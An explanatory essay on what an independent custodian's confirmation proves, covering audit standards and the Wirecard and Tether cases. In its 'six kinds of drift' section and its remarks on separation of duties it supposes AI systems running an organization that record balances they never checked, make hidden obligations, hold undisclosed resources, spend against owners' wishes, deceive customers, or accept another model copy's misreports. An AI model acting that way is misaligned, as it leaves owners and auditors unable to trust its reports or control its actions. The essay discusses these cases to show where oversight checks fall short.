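# What independent custody proves and what it cannot show about an organization

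## What a custodian's statement says

Custody is an arrangement in which one party holds money, securities or other property for another and keeps a record of what it holds. A bank does this for a company's cash, a custodian bank does it for a pension fund's shares, and some specialist firms do it for digital coins. (In law a bank deposit is usually a debt that the bank owes the depositor, while shares in custody remain the client's property. For the purpose of checking a report the two work much alike, since somebody outside the organization has a record of the amount.)

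The custodian matters to other people because it is independent of the organization whose assets it holds. An organization's principals are the people it ought to serve and answer to, such as owners, clients or citizens. Most of them see the organization only through its own reports. If a company reports 10 million in the bank, its shareholders, or an auditor acting for them, can ask the bank whether the money exists instead of trusting the company's finance department.

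That check is strong evidence of the balance, but it covers less than the word "independent" suggests. The bank's answer does not show what the company owes, whether a lender has first claim on the money, what the company has privately promised, or whether its spending benefits the shareholders. Human-run firms have exploited all of these gaps. They deserve a fresh look in an AI-run organization, meaning one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, whoever legally owns it, because its principals may have no finance director to question and the systems that make the decisions may also write the reports.

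### Holding, ordering and recording

Accountants divide the handling of any asset into custody (holding it), authorization (deciding when it moves) and recording (writing down what happened), and they try to give these jobs to different people. The usual reason, given in the University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)*, is that no employee or group of employees should be able both to commit a fraud and to conceal it.

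Suppose a cashier also keeps the ledger. She takes 1,000 from the cash box and records a payment of 1,000 to a supplier who does not exist. The ledger and the box still agree, so comparing them does not reveal the theft. If a colleague keeps the ledger instead, the same theft leaves the box 1,000 short of the books, and she has to recruit the colleague or tamper with his entries to hide it. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook* adds a fourth job, reconciliation, which includes checking that each deposit was made correctly. In its example of a local government, an employee named Robert handles cash but cannot adjust the accounting records or transfer funds, and his three colleagues never handle customers' payments.

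The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets internal-control rules for federal agencies, gives similar advice in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Managers should consider separating authority, custody and accounting, and should design some other control where an agency has too few staff to do so. GAO acknowledges that separation lowers the risk of managers overriding the controls but cannot rule it out, because two or more employees can collude.

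An outside custodian takes the job of holding assets out of the organization and keeps its own records, because it has to know what it owes each client. Management can still enter any number in its own ledger. But to keep a false number from being discovered when the two sets of records are compared, it must also corrupt the custodian, forge the custodian's answer or keep the checker from asking. All of these are possible, but each is much harder than making a false entry, and each involves someone who might talk or a document that a phone call might expose as false.

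Management normally keeps the power to order payments. The custodian moves money when an authorized person tells it to, so outside custody protects the record of an asset much better than it controls how the asset is used.

It is less clear how separation of duties works in an organization where AI systems do the jobs. In a footnote, GAO asks managers who rely on AI to inform or execute decisions to control the risks in its data sources and in how those data are processed. The footnote does not address whether two AI agents count as two people. If one copy of a model approves payments and another keeps the ledger, the organization chart shows two roles, but whatever leads the first copy to misreport could also lead the second to accept the misreport, even if the two do not conspire. A custodian with its own staff and software does not share this weakness unless it runs on the same model.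 This seems the best reason for an AI-run organization to have one.

### Getting the answer directly

A checker can get a custodian's statement directly from the custodian or as a copy from the organization. Auditors prefer the direct route. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. A confirmation, which is an outside party's direct answer to a checker's question about an account or a contract, meets both conditions.

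The practice owes much to a scandal at the American company McKesson & Robbins, which reported fraudulent inventories and customer debts. Its auditors missed the fraud, having never written to the supposed customers. In 1939 the American accounting profession responded by requiring auditors to confirm customer debts with the customers themselves. *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023), published by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, includes this history and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's reasons for rewriting the rule. The board's old standard did not require auditors to confirm cash held by third parties, though many large audit firms did so anyway.

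Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), in force for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, when cash is a significant account, the auditor should either confirm it with whoever holds it or look directly at the holder's own records, for instance by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. Much of the standard deals with keeping the audited company from interfering with the exchange. The auditor chooses the items, sends the request to somebody who knows the answer and receives the reply. If the bank replies to the company instead, the auditor has to ask for the reply again. An oral reply alone does not count. A reply that comes from an unexpected address or lacks a signature may mean that somebody has intercepted the exchange.

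These rules matter because a confirmation that has passed through the company's hands is little more reliable than the company's own word. PCAOB inspectors had found audits in which company personnel helped send or receive confirmations. The SEC notice also cites press reports that auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company, may have failed to check directly with a Singapore bank whether it held the cash Wirecard claimed to have there.

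The wording of the request also matters. An auditor can write "our client reports 10 million, do you agree?" or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB thinks the blank form may give more reliable evidence but draw fewer replies, because filling it in takes more effort. The weakest form requires a reply only if the bank disagrees. No reply might then mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter, so under the standard such requests are not sufficient on their own. Even a well-drafted request can go unanswered because, as several commenters on the draft rule pointed out, no law or regulation obliges third parties to reply.

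### The claims behind a set of accounts

When managers publish accounts, they make several different claims, which auditors call assertions. AS 1105 groups them into five categories. The table omits one of these, presentation and disclosure, because it concerns how the accounts classify and describe things and has little to do with custody. The table also separates existence from occurrence, which AS 1105 combines, to make them easier to follow. For each remaining claim, it shows what a custodian can contribute.

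| Claim | What it means | What a custodian's confirmation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A stated asset is really there on a stated date | Strong support, from the custodian's own records |
| Rights and obligations | The organization holds or controls the rights to the asset, and the debts in the accounts are its own | Support, if the request asks whose account it is and who else has a claim on it |
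| Completeness | The accounts leave out nothing that belongs in them, above all no debt | Partial support, limited to dealings with that custodian |
| Valuation | The amounts in the accounts are appropriate | Good for cash, often weak for securities |
| Occurrence | Recorded transactions really took place | Support for payments through the account, none for what the payments bought |

Independent custody provides its strongest evidence about whether assets exist, but only as of a particular date. An organization can pass the check with money that arrives the day before and leaves the day after. A proof of reserves, a report or cryptographic demonstration that a firm controls stated assets at a stated time, has the same limit.

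A custodian's statement is weaker evidence of what assets are worth than of how many are held. A custodian that holds 100,000 shares of a private company can count them but, as the PCAOB observed when it explained the new rule, may not know their value. Similarly, a customer may confirm a debt of 20,000 without intending to pay it in full.

Authorities seem to disagree about whether confirmation can support a claim of completeness. AS 2310 says that a well-designed confirmation can, and gives debt as an example. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) takes a narrower view in its non-binding guidance, *GS 016 Bank Confirmation Requests* (2022), which gives an example of a confirmation that provides evidence of existence but not of valuation or completeness. A commenter on the draft of AS 2310 wanted similar language, saying that confirmation generally tests existence and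 does not test claims such as valuation. The PCAOB refused because it thought that such a limit might stop auditors from using confirmation where it would work for other claims.

Most of this disagreement goes away once we distinguish a complete list of one bank's loans from a complete list of the organization's debts. A bank can report that it has lent the organization 7 million, and if the loan is missing from the accounts, the auditor has caught an omission. But the bank usually has no way of knowing what other banks have lent, so its reply cannot establish that no debt is missing. The Australian guidance expects auditors to ask banks about loans, which suggests the answers are useful, but it warns against relying on the bank's letter alone.

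They also have reasons that concern the bank's own knowledge. A large bank may be unable to gather everything its departments know about one client, or may leave a question on the form blank. Some banks attach disclaimers. The AUASB's example is a warning that the reply comes from electronic sources that may not contain all the information the bank holds. A routine disclaimer of liability does little harm, but this warning leaves the auditor unsure whether the reply is complete, which is what the auditor wanted to establish.

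To check that the bank information is complete, the guidance also suggests that the auditor consult the client's relationship manager at the bank, read the minutes of meetings that may have approved new accounts, and search the cash records for unusual flows. It further suggests questioning the client's treasury staff and asking management to confirm in writing that the information is complete. These last two steps rely on the organization's own word, so they are of little use to an auditor who already doubts it.

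### Asking about loans and pledges

An auditor can ask a bank to confirm more than the balance. The AUASB's list of possible requests includes current accounts, deposits, overdrafts, term loans, guarantees, unused credit limits, currency contracts, options and swaps. It also includes accounts that the organization opened or closed during the year, which can reveal an account that was empty on the date of the check. The list also covers items that the bank holds as security for the organization's debts to it.

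A security of this kind is a pledge, which gives a creditor the right to take an asset if a debt goes unpaid. The pledge doesn't change the account's balance, but the organization could lose that money to the creditor. The Australian list covers security for debts *to the bank*. If the organization has pledged its account to another lender, the bank will know only if someone has told it or if the pledge required its cooperation. An honest custodian can therefore say at most that it has no record of such a pledge.

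American auditors have more discretion about these questions than about the balance. Where cash is significant, they should confirm it or inspect the holder's records directly. For other financial relationships, AS 2310 requires them only to consider asking, depending on how risky they judge the accounts to be. Its examples are lines of credit, other borrowing, guarantees and compensating balances (deposits that a borrower agrees to keep with the lender). An auditor who rates the risk as low may therefore ask only about the balance.

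A side agreement is even harder to detect. It is a promise kept out of the main contract or the accounts that changes what they mean, such as an unrecorded assurance that a buyer may return the goods. The PCAOB wants auditors to consider confirming the terms of a complex or unusual transaction when those terms carry a significant risk. It mentions undisclosed side agreements, including oral ones, "where the auditor has reason to believe that such agreements may exist", so the auditor needs to suspect one first. Usually the party who can confirm the agreement is whoever received the promise, and the custodian may never have heard of the deal.

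### Ten million in the account

Suppose a custodian confirms directly to the auditor that an organization has 10 million in its account. The confirmation is genuine, and the money is there.

The organization owes 9 million. Of this, 7 million is a loan secured on the account, and the other 2 million is unpaid bills from suppliers who hold no security. Two sums give a better idea of its position:

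- free assets = 10 million − 7 million = 3 million
- net worth = 10 million − 9 million = 1 million

Free assets are what remains after the secured lender's claim is set aside, and suppliers rely on them for payment. Net worth is what would be left for the owners after everyone had been paid. The statement of holdings still correctly shows 10 million.

Before it borrowed, the organization had 3 million in the account and owed its suppliers 2 million, so its net worth was already 1 million. The loan more than tripled the balance but did not make the owners richer. Someone who saw only the custody statements would have concluded that the organization had a very good quarter.

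How much a checker learns depends on what they ask the custodian. If the checker asks only for the balance, the custodian will report 10 million. If the checker also asks about loans and security, a custodian that made the 7 million loan itself will report it, and the checker can then work out the free assets. But if another lender made the loan and never notified the custodian, the custodian can truthfully answer that it knows of none. Either way, the custodian has no particular reason to know about the 2 million owed to suppliers. To find that debt, an auditor would have to write to the suppliers or look at what the organization paid in the weeks after the date of the accounts.

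If the account held shares instead of cash and their price fell by 15 percent, the holdings would be worth 8.5 million against debts of 9 million, and the organization would be insolvent. The secured lender could still recover its 7 million in full. The suppliers, who are owed 2 million, would share the remaining 1.5 million, or 75 cents on the dollar, and the owners would get nothing. A custodian that lists holdings by number of shares would send the same list as before the fall.

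### Six kinds of drift

All of this applies whoever runs the organization, but the principals of an AI-run organization have to worry about more than fraud. A business is AI-run if a language model decides its prices, stock and purchases, even if an ordinary company owns it, but a bank whose loan officers only consult a model is not. An AI-run business can move away from its owners' wishes through deceit, a mistake, a badly stated goal, or a long run of small decisions that nobody reviewed. These are all causes of drift, which is movement of an organization's conduct away from what its principals want, without their having decided on it. If the owners vote to borrow against the company's cash, that may be foolish, but it is not drift, because they decided on it.

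Six kinds of drift bear on custody.

1. *Assets invented or missing.* The organization reports 10 million and the custodian holds 6 million, or has never heard of the account. Theft could explain this, and so could an AI bookkeeper that wrote down a balance it never looked up. This kind of drift makes the existence claim false.

2. *Assets pledged.* The 10 million is there, but the organization has given a creditor the right to take 7 million of it. The claim at stake is the one about rights and obligations.

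3. *Obligations taken on out of sight.* The organization has borrowed, guaranteed another firm's debt or promised its customers refunds, and its accounts do not show it. An AI system that deals with thousands of customers can make a great many small promises in an afternoon, and each may bind the organization to something. Completeness fails, on the side of debts.

4. *Resources held outside custody.* The organization controls something valuable that the custodian does not hold and its principals do not know about: an account at another bank, a digital wallet, prepaid computing time, goods in a warehouse. Completeness fails here as well, on the side of assets. The custodian's statement is accurate about everything the custodian has.

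5. *Authorized spending that does not serve the principals.* Whoever has the right to order payments orders one, the custodian carries it out and the ledger records it correctly. The money goes on something that the owners would have refused had anybody asked them. Every claim in the table can be true of such a payment, because those claims concern whether the accounts match the facts.

6. *Gains made by means the principals would forbid.* The organization deceives its customers or fixes prices with its competitors, and the proceeds go into the account. The money exists, it may carry no debt or pledge, and the custodian correctly confirms a higher balance than it did the month before.

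## Wirecard and the money said to be held by a trustee

Wirecard, a payments company in Munich, is probably the best-known recent case of the first kind of drift, in which assets are invented or missing. When it entered Germany's main share index in September 2018, investors valued it at 24.6 billion euros, according to Fortune (2020). In June 2020 it admitted that 1.9 billion euros of its cash did not exist, and collapsed into insolvency. The cash was supposed to be in escrow accounts in Asia, where a trustee holds money for other parties and releases it on agreed terms. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had given it clean audit opinions for almost a decade, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*.

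### How the cash came to be in escrow

Wirecard handled card payments for merchants. In parts of Asia it claimed to work through three partner companies, based in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which processed payments for merchants that Wirecard sent them. The partners kept a commission from the merchants' fees and owed Wirecard the rest. According to Wirecard's accounts, this business brought in half of its revenue and all of its profit.

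Very little of the profit reached Wirecard's own accounts, and there was a plausible commercial explanation. Wirecard had agreed to cover the partners' losses, for instance when a cardholder reversed a payment, and to put up cash as security for that promise. The partners therefore paid most of what they owed Wirecard into escrow accounts as that security.

In October 2019, after the Financial Times had questioned whether some of the customers existed, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate. According to KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), dated 27 April, Wirecard's ledgers for 2016 to 2018 recorded that the partners had paid about 1 billion euros into escrow and 85 million into accounts at Wirecard Bank, a Wirecard subsidiary. KPMG could trace the 85 million, about 8 percent of the total, on bank statements, but it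 had no bank statement for the billion.

KPMG's published report does not name the trustee or the bank where he supposedly kept the money. Press reports that the SEC later cited put the bank in Singapore. In late 2019 the trustee ended the relationship and recommended a lawyer in Manila as his successor. Wirecard told KPMG that the balances had moved to two other banks. These were the Philippine banks that said in June 2020 that they held no such accounts.

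### The trustee's letters

Every quarter the first trustee confirmed a single total for each Wirecard company, without listing any deposits or withdrawals. Wirecard's accountants then adjusted the ledger to match the new total in one entry. KPMG found no discrepancies between the ledger and the balances that the trustee had confirmed to EY, but this was to be expected because the ledger entries came from the trustee's confirmations.

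The trustee was an intermediary. Wirecard said the cash was at a bank, and only the bank could confirm this from its own records. The trustee's letters came from outside Wirecard, like the confirmations that auditors value, but as evidence that the cash existed they were only as reliable as he was. KPMG received no evidence that Wirecard had ever assessed his reliability, and Wirecard did not even have his firm's annual accounts for those years.

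Some of the letters gave EY reason for doubt. The German parliament's committee of inquiry into Wirecard appointed investigators from the audit firm Rödl & Partner, who searched EY's working papers for confirmations from a trustee called Citadelle, apparently the one in KPMG's report. The committee asked whether EY could have noticed signs of manipulation in the signatures on one of them. Rödl & Partner's *Addendum zu unserem Bericht vom 16. April 2021* (2021) describes two confirmations dated 2 December 2016. One omitted the account numbers that earlier confirmations had included. The investigators thought this omission, together with two other irregularities, could justify doubts about the document, since trustees and banks normally give account numbers.

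In its final report, parts of which European Investors published in translation, the committee concluded that EY had seriously neglected essential audit procedures. This is the finding of a political body, not a court. EY had letters about the balance on file but, if the press reports are right, no answer from the bank itself.

### Six months without a bank's answer

KPMG considered statements or confirmations from the first trustee's bank absolutely necessary to prove that the funds existed. It asked for them but received none for 2016, 2017 or 2018. Wirecard said the trustee had ended the contract and no longer answered its inquiries.

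The documents for the new accounts were more detailed. In February and March 2020 KPMG received electronic copies of statements for four accounts at the two Philippine banks. Each account opened with a deposit of 1,000 euros and received a second payment on 16 December 2019. All four were in the new trustee's name, and Wirecard's name did not appear on the statements. Yet KPMG's report reproduces a reply in which Wirecard had told the Financial Times that its trust accounts were in Wirecard's name and that it could use the money at any time. KPMG had doubts about the second claim as well, because the cash served as security and Wirecard would have had to replace it with other collateral if it drew the balance below an agreed minimum.

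In early March a KPMG team went to Manila with Wirecard's chief operating officer, its head of compliance and a member of its finance staff. The lawyer talked for about an hour, much of it about his career. He confirmed that he had opened accounts for Wirecard but could not tell them for which Wirecard companies, and he promised to send the documents later. This account comes from Alexander Geschonneck, a KPMG forensic specialist, who testified to the inquiry committee that November (Deutscher Bundestag, *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/8*, 2020). He had not gone on the trip himself and relied on his colleagues' written record.

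The group then visited two bank branches for a few minutes each. At the first, a man who introduced himself as the branch manager confirmed orally that accounts existed. At the second, the employee who answered had already appeared briefly at the meeting with the lawyer. Her name was also on a written confirmation that had arrived some weeks earlier, though Geschonneck added "if we believe the name" and did not accuse her of anything. Nobody at either branch produced a document or gave a balance, and the team would have to ask head office for papers.

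Two weeks later EY received what appeared to be proper bank confirmations, dated 16 and 17 March, which named Wirecard companies as the owners of the funds. EY passed scans to KPMG. Two of the balances were each 1,000 euros lower than the bank statements implied. KPMG was told that the bank had left out the trustee's own opening deposit. The lawyer had mentioned a deposit of about that size in Manila, so the statements, the confirmations and the interview all supported one another. But none of them had come to KPMG from a department responsible for answering auditors at either bank. KPMG had asked for a reply from such a department and was told that the pandemic had delayed it.

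Someone inside Wirecard forged at least one set of papers for the auditors. KPMG wanted to see the authorization for a 50 million euro payment that Wirecard had received in 2018, supposedly from one of the escrow accounts. A real payment would have had one. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), the former head of accounting admitted forging papers about the payment but denied any part in the wider fraud.

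KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. Their totals differed from the partners' statements for that month by at most 0.017 percent, and at that stage KPMG had no significant doubts about the data. It had not yet matched the records to payments into the trust accounts or asked the merchants about them. An AI-run organization could produce consistent records on this scale with very little effort, so agreement among its own files should be treated as weak evidence until someone outside the organization has confirmed part of them.

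KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard presented this as good news, announcing on 28 April in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) argued that the revenues had been verified to the standard of an ordinary annual audit, and that KPMG had merely applied the stricter standard of a forensic investigation. It listed the trustees' balance confirmations among the supporting documents.

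The distinction has some merit, because a forensic investigator may follow a single payment from end to end, while an auditor normally works from samples. But asking a bank about a client's largest cash balances is ordinary audit work. The committee's chairman asked Geschonneck whether checking with the bank might be too complicated or expensive. Geschonneck would not name a price, but he thought the need for the effort was not open to debate when a third party held the assets.

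### The banks answer

On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that its auditor, EY, could not obtain enough evidence for 1.9 billion euros in trust accounts and had found signs of spurious confirmations. The next day BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands separately denied any business relationship with Wirecard, according to BusinessWorld's *Wirecard's $2.1B did not enter PHL*. Fortune reported that a rogue employee had forged signatures and that BDO had taken the matter to the Philippine central bank. Markus Braun, Wirecard's chief executive, resigned on 19 June.

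The central bank's governor, Benjamin Diokno, added on the Sunday that, according to an initial report, no money had entered the Philippines (Villanueva, 2020, *Probe shows no Wirecard funds in PH banks*). On 22 June Wirecard's board conceded that the 1.9 billion probably did not exist. The central bank and the country's anti-money-laundering council were still cautious in July, saying in a joint statement that "current available evidence" showed the money had not entered the banking system (Agcaoili, 2020, *No evidence Wirecard fund entered Philippines*).

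KPMG had spent almost six months reviewing contracts, ledgers and screenshots and conducting interviews, but could not establish whether the money was there. Each of the two banks could settle whether it held the money by checking its own books, without understanding the partner business or deciding which of Wirecard's papers were authentic. A checker can find out from an independent custodian whether it holds an asset even when the organization's own records are too poor to use or have no detectable faults.

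### When a holder's answer can be trusted

Wirecard's auditors had plenty of answers that seemed to come from outside the company. What they lacked was an answer that met three conditions.

The checker has to choose whom to contact. In Manila, the investigators met a trustee whom Wirecard had engaged, and then visited bank branches with Wirecard's managers. A checker who independently looks up the bank's head office and writes to the department that handles audit inquiries is much harder to deceive.

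The reply also has to reach the auditor without passing through the organization, as AS 2310 requires and Geschonneck told the committee. The March confirmations were addressed to EY. KPMG saw only scans of them and could not yet judge how reliable they were.

Finally, the organization must neither control nor bribe the holder. Wirecard Bank's statements for the 85 million euros did not meet this condition because the bank belonged to the group under investigation, although nothing suggests that the statements were false. The branch visits raise the possibility that an employee of a genuine bank answers falsely, or that a forger uses her name, without the bank's management knowing. The people and systems that prepare the reply must therefore be independent too, and a custodian run by an AI system could fail this requirement without anybody taking a bribe.

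If all three conditions hold, a custodian's answer is very good evidence of whether the money is there. If EY had asked the right department at the Singapore bank in 2016, it could have learned whether the bank held the balance stated in the trustee's letter. That might have ended the affair years earlier, though Wirecard could have blamed the trustee and named another bank.

### Where the money went, if there was any

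The banks' denials established that the money was not with them, but left open whether anyone had ever earned it. Braun's defence depends on this distinction. He says the partner business was real and that Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer who disappeared in 2020, diverted the profits with accomplices and without Braun's knowledge.

BDO and the Bank of the Philippine Islands would have given the same answer if Braun were right, if the business had been fictitious from the start, or if real money had sat in Singapore until 2019 and vanished before reaching Manila. Even the central bank could report only on money in the Philippines.

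Even if the banks had confirmed every euro, that would have shown that the cash existed, but not where it came from. KPMG noted that the payments of 16 December 2019, as they appeared on the statements it had received, could not be linked to anything the partners owed. To find out whether the partners had earned the money, someone would have had to trace payments back to merchants and their customers.

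Braun's lawyers have tried to supply that kind of evidence. His written defence, *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, argues that payments into the partners' accounts were proceeds of the partner business and that others shifted some of that business to outside companies. It also cites a data store with 2 billion transaction records a year. The data store belonged to Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai and is now the main witness against Braun. The defence also argues that Bellenhaus is not credible. His records could still be accurate, but they would need support from someone else.

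So far Braun has not persuaded the judges. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that the court had found no sign that the partner business existed and no indication of embezzlement, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Bellenhaus, himself a defendant, has largely confirmed the charges. The insolvency administrator concluded that the partner business had probably never existed, and cash.ch's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht*, from November 2026, reports that he has found no trace of the money. The lack of any sign of real business with the partners is stronger evidence against Braun's account than the failure to find the money, since a competent thief would also try to leave no trace.

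A civil court in Munich declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void because they materially overstated the company's assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged. The criminal court, however, has to decide what each defendant did and knew.

That trial began in December 2022. Prosecutors accuse Braun and two other former managers of inflating the accounts with invented revenues, and put the damage at 3 billion euros. Recent reports from the trial give the missing balance as 1.7 billion euros, not the 1.9 billion that Wirecard announced in 2020. Braun, who has been in custody since July 2020, maintains that he is innocent, and the third defendant, the former head of accounting, denies complicity. As of 3 December 2026, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after the closing speeches and a full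 day's address from Braun, though Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* warned of possible further delays.

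## Tether, Bitfinex and money that was there on the day of the check

One honest answer from the right bank would have exposed Wirecard. Tether's banks did answer, and nobody has shown that their answers were false, but anyone who relied on them was misled about how the company kept its money between checks.

Tether issues a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth a fixed amount of ordinary money, in this case one US dollar. A customer pays a dollar for a token and can later return the token for a dollar. In the meantime, Tether holds the dollar, or something bought with it, in its reserve. The tokens move on blockchains, which are public ledgers, so anyone can count them. This makes a stablecoin issuer look unusually easy to check, because its biggest debt is public and only its bank balance seems to be missing.

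Until February 2019, Tether's website stated that every token was "always backed 1-to-1 by traditional currency held in our reserves". Two American authorities disputed this. In February 2021, Tether and Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to pay 18.5 million dollars to settle with the New York Attorney General, without admitting wrongdoing. In October 2021, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, fined Tether 41 million dollars. Tether neither admitted nor denied the CFTC's findings. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, Tether and Bitfinex had common owners and shared a chief executive, a chief financial officer and a general counsel.

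### The account that opened on the day of the review

In March 2017 the American bank Wells Fargo stopped clearing payments for Tether and Bitfinex, and Tether went about six months without a regular bank. *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*, published by ACAMS, a professional body for anti-money-laundering specialists, describes where Tether's money was held instead. Tether kept up to 61.5 million dollars at the Bank of Montreal, in an account that its general counsel held in trust for it. Bitfinex held most of the rest, eventually about 382 million dollars, in its own account at Noble Bank in Puerto Rico, where it was mixed with Bitfinex's operating funds and its customers' money. Tether recorded this sum as a debt owed by Bitfinex.

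Over the same summer the number of tokens in circulation grew from about 110 million to 442 million. Rumours spread that Tether was short of dollars, and it hired Friedman LLP, a New York accounting firm, to compare its cash with its tokens. Tether chose the date of the check, 15 September 2017, in advance. That day Tether opened an account at Noble Bank in its own name, and Bitfinex transferred 382,064,782 dollars into it. Friedman checked the balance at eight that evening and, according to CoinDesk (2018), reported 442.9 million dollars, slightly more than the number of tokens.

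The day before the check, the trust account held at most $61.5 million, about 14 percent of the amount needed to back the tokens. The rest of the backing was a claim on Bitfinex.

Friedman LLP's *Memorandum Regarding Consulting Services Performed* (2017) restricted its findings to 8:00 p.m. on that date, stated that the firm had checked nothing before or after, and offered no assurance. The firm had not reviewed the terms of Tether's agreements with its banks. The memorandum was for Tether's management only, but Tether published it, and Tether's *Announcement Transparency Update* (2017) warned readers that it was neither an audit nor an attestation. A careful reader therefore knew that the figures described a single evening. However, The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million* (2021) quotes the Attorney General's objection that no reader could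 reasonably have guessed that the money had arrived that same morning.

According to the companies, this was Tether's own reserve, which Bitfinex had been holding for it. If so, the transfer made the tokens safer without making Tether richer. If Bitfinex had failed on 14 September, Tether would probably have had to compete with Bitfinex's customers for whatever was in the account.

### A letter from Deltec and the transfers that followed

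A year later, Bitfinex itself needed help. It relied on Crypto Capital, a payment processor in Panama that by mid-2018 held about $1 billion for it, more than 80 percent of its customers' deposits. Crypto Capital then told Bitfinex that authorities in Poland and Portugal had frozen over $500 million, and Bitfinex had increasing trouble withdrawing money. The chief financial officer of both Bitfinex and Tether called this a "liquidity crisis".

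Tether sent Bitfinex 400 million dollars in August and September 2018, from one account at Deltec Bank in the Bahamas to another. About a month later, Bitfinex settled the transfer by returning 400 million tokens. No dollars had to return for Tether's reserves to match its debts again, because cancelling the tokens cut those debts by as much as its cash had fallen.

On 1 November Tether announced that it banked with Deltec and published a letter in which the bank confirmed that Tether's account had held $1,831,322,828 the day before. CoinDesk's *Tether Produces Letter Confirming Dollar Deposits But Bank Hedges* pointed out that the letter named no signatory and that Deltec disclaimed all liability for it. Some people suspected the letter was fake, but The Block's *Deltec chairman confirms the authenticity of Tether's banking relationship letter* (2018) reported that the bank's chairman had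 confirmed it was genuine. Bitcoin Magazine (2018) counted about 1.78 billion tokens in circulation at the time, so the balance in the letter covered them with about $50 million to spare.

The next day Tether resumed sending money to Bitfinex. ACAMS, reporting on the New York settlement, counts five transfers in November totaling $475 million, while the CFTC put the November transfers at $625 million. If nothing else changed, the cash at Deltec then covered between 68 and 76 percent of the tokens. In exchange, Bitfinex told Crypto Capital to credit Tether with the same amount in its ledger. The CFTC thought the money behind those entries was at least encumbered and more likely inaccessible.

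The companies did not disclose the transfers. In March 2019 they finalized a credit agreement that retroactively turned the transfers into a loan, which they say Bitfinex had fully repaid by January 2021. Tether's announcement on 1 November 2018 that dollars in its bank accounts fully backed its tokens may well have been true that day. But it was no longer true by the next day, and people relied on it for months when buying tokens.

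### How the CFTC arrived at 27.6 percent

The CFTC compared the ordinary currency in Tether's accounts with the tokens in circulation for each of the 791 days from 2 September 2016 to 1 November 2018. Tether had enough currency to cover the tokens on 218 of those days, or 27.6 percent, and too little on the other 573.

The CFTC counted only accounts in Tether's own name or held in trust for it. It left out money in Bitfinex's accounts, debts owed to Tether, and investments such as commercial paper (short-term loans to companies). The 27.6 percent is therefore not the share of days on which Tether could have met its debts. In its response to the order, Tether argued that the CFTC had not found the tokens short of backing, only that the reserve was not always all in cash in an account under Tether's name. The order also records Tether's claim that it had never failed to honour a redemption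 request. The companies' lawyer told The Block that the New York findings concerned only the nature and timing of certain disclosures.

This fairly describes what the CFTC measured, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds because Tether had told the public it held cash in its own accounts. A claim on an affiliate is also worth only what the affiliate can pay, and in late 2018 Bitfinex was struggling to pay.

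The daily count also shows how little anyone could infer from Friedman's visit. Only 378 of the 791 days came before 15 September 2017, so even if Tether was short on all of them, it was short on another 195 days after an accountant had found the tokens fully covered. The count ends on the day Tether published Deltec's letter, so it excludes the shortfall that the New York Attorney General dated from 2 November 2018.

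### Borrowed money

Suppose an issuer has 100 million tokens outstanding but only 60 million dollars. On the morning of a check, a sister company lends it 40 million dollars without taking security. The bank confirms a balance of 100 million dollars, the blockchain shows 100 million tokens, and the checker reports that the two figures match. Because the loan is unsecured, the bank could also truthfully confirm that the money isn't pledged to anyone. But the issuer now owes 140 million dollars, including the loan, so it is still 40 million short. It repays the loan that evening.

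Nobody has found that the 382 million in Tether's account was borrowed. Friedman would have reported the same balance if it had been.

The PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), which was written by staff in the investor advocate's office and is not a rule of the board, warned about this problem in proof-of-reserves reports. These reports had become popular with crypto exchanges and stablecoin issuers whose customers were nervous about withdrawals. Investors cannot learn from such a report whether the company borrowed the assets or lent them out the next day, and the work probably does not cover what the company owes. In some engagements, the company's managers choose the checker's procedures, and the checker gives no view on whether those procedures were enough.

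The staff concluded that such reports give investors no meaningful assurance. This seems slightly too harsh when a bank has answered the checker directly. But customers mostly want to know whether they will get their money back, and for that purpose the warning is right. It also applies to cryptographic proofs. A firm can show that it controls the coins in a digital wallet by signing a message with the wallet's private key, but somebody may have lent it the coins or the key.

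### Which checks would have caught it

One fix is to stop telling the company when the check will happen. If a checker had picked one date at random from the CFTC's 791 days, the chance of finding a shortfall would have been 72 percent. With three dates picked independently, the chance of finding at least one shortfall rises to about 98 percent.

Tether tried a surprise date once. It hired a law firm, Freeh, Sporkin & Sullivan (2018), which chose 1 June 2018 without telling Tether in advance and obtained sworn statements from Tether's two banks. The banks held 2.545 billion dollars against 2.538 billion tokens, and both described the money as unencumbered. This was a better check than Friedman's, but hardly ideal. Tether had come to hire the firm through a partner who sat on the advisory board of one of the banks, and the firm assumed without further inquiry that the bank staff were authorized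 to answer and had answered correctly. The check also covered only one day. On the CFTC's figures, the tokens could have been fully backed on up to 218 of the 413 days from Friedman's review to the end of the count, so passing on one of them was not very informative.

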